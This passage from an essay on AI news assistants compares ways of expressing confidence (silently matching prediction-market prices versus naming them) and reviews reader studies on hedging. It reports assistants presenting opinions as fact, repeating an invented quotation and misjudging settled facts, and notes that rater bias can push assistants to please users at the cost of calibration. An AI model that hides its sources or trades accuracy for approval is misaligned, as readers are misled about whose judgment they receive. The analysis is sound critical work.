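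### Objections to silent matching

Most past events have no market, so a supporter of matching could suggest that the assistant use aggregates where they exist and sources everywhere else. This is workable, but it mixes two kinds of confidence. In "At least 40 people died in the shelling, but the governments will probably sign", the first claim comes from a ministry and the second from traders, but the reader can't tell. The suggestion is more convincing if the assistant names the market.

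An assistant that matches its confidence to market prices without saying so also hides how much its answer depends on traders. Readers may then treat the answer and the market price as separate evidence, and if they trade, this can help a false price persist. One could reply that every summary has inputs the reader can't see, and that the company could explain its use of market prices on a help page.

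A help page would be better than nothing, but it wouldn't show users which sentences are based on prices. Under OpenAI's Spec, the model should also support human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users can do that more easily if they can see where an estimate came from and reject it.

A related problem is that a reader who sees only "very likely" doesn't learn that the mediators were optimistic, that Trump was less so, or that the 84% came from a thin market. The assistant could keep the attributed statements and match only the confidence of its own sentence to the market price, but it would still present the traders' opinion as its own, without a source.

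In a closely similar case from the toolkit, Copilot presented as fact the White House's account of how Trump had calculated his tariffs. A journalist at Radio-Canada pointed out that several economists had refuted that account. Yezza and colleagues classify this as a failure to signpost opinion. A price is a different sort of opinion, often a well-informed one, but readers have the same reason to know whose opinion it is.

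The last objection is that many assistants might repeat one error. If each assistant made its own estimate, some would be too high and others too low. If they all used the same price, they would all be wrong together. Suppose that each of $n$ assistants has a typical error of $\sigma$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of any two. The typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

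Suppose ten assistants are each typically off by 15 points and a market price is typically off by 10. If the correlation between the assistants' errors is 0.2, their average is off by about 8 points, so switching them all to the market price would make the public's overall impression less accurate. If the correlation is 0.6, their average is off by 12 points, and switching would make it more accurate.

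The correlation between assistants' errors is probably not low. Assistants draw on many of the same articles, and six of them repeated the same invented quotation about Moldovans and sheep. Most people also ask one assistant rather than ten, so in this example a reader's typical error would fall from 15 points to 10. The shared error is more worrying when someone has caused it deliberately, because a campaign that moved one price would change every assistant's wording at once.

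If assistants say openly that they are quoting Polymarket's price, a reader who sees 84% in three assistants' answers can tell that all three got it from there. The answers still share any error in that price.

### The trouble with quoting the price

A percentage looks precise and may distract readers from the rest of the answer. They have to notice that the 84% covers a ceasefire extension as well as a new agreement, and that either must happen by a deadline. Even professionals who discuss these numbers can misdescribe them, as CNN's presenters did with the odds on Greenland.

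Details about time and depth help only if people understand them. "$21,000 on offer" probably means little to someone who has never used an exchange, so the example above adds that a small trade could have moved the figure. ChatGPT's World Cup cards only partly met this standard, because they named Kalshi but didn't give the market's depth.

An assistant with a strict rule about depth would have left out the 84% and given the same answer as under source fidelity. An assistant following a cautious version of the fourth standard would therefore add a price to a small share of stories and follow its sources in the rest. I expect this would serve readers better than silent matching, mainly because they could see when the assistant was relying on traders, but nobody has compared the two with real readers.

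### How readers respond to hedges and numbers

An assistant's wording matters only if readers react to it. In an early study, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. The improvement seemed to come from following fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though people still followed some.

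Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. News writing mostly uses impersonal phrases, so a summary that copies a reporter's hedges may affect readers less than one in which the assistant says it is unsure. This slightly favours the second standard. But medical questions have known answers, and people may react differently to doubt about an event that hasn't happened.

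Readers may also respond to features of a text other than its hedges. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence made people's estimates more accurate. A long summary of the Iran talks could therefore leave readers too sure of its claims even if it kept every "reportedly".

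More hedging is not always better. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play a word-guessing game with help from a model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance. However, each of the six groups had only about 26 people, and a word game is very different from war reporting.

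Numerical ranges seem to reduce trust less than vague warnings do. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Telling people that a figure was uncertain reduced their trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of a numerical range. For a death toll, this supports writing "between 30 and 50" instead of "the exact figure is uncertain", provided that a source gives the range. The experiments dealt with facts such as official statistics, so they don't show how people would react to an 84% chance from a betting exchange.

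Developers may still have a commercial reason to avoid hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the people whose ratings companies use to train models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. If users share this bias, an assistant that adapts to their tastes could become less well calibrated while its satisfaction scores rise.

### Hedging settled facts

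Hedging can do harm when the evidence is strong. Suppose a claim is 99% certain, but "reportedly" and "some sources suggest" leave the reader only 70% confident in it. The reader's expected Brier score is 0.094, compared with 0.0099 for someone who is 99% confident. The hedging makes the expected error more than nine times as large, and it may also lead the reader to think the matter is in dispute.

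OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. That ranking suits settled facts better than forecasts. If a ceasefire has a 50% chance of being signed, "the governments will sign" has the same chance of counting as a confident right answer, even though nobody had grounds for saying it.

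OpenAI's 2025 version told the assistant to answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", where there was no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Both rules require the model to identify correctly what is settled, which Gemini failed to do when it denied that two astronauts had been stuck in space. An assistant with old information can challenge a true premise when it applies the rule on false ones.

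Matching the confidence of its sources gives an assistant some protection against hedging established facts, because current articles reported the astronauts' long stay as plain fact. Matching aggregates such as market prices gives very little, since exchanges rarely list contracts on things everyone can already verify. Where a contract does exist, fees and the wait for payment may keep its price a cent or two below a dollar after the event, so an assistant that translated 98 cents into "almost certainly" would be hedging a fact.

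When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini declined to link to any of the broadcaster's reporting, saying the answer was too widely known to need it. Yezza and colleagues list this as an example of inappropriate tone. A link would have let the user check this settled fact without making it sound doubtful.
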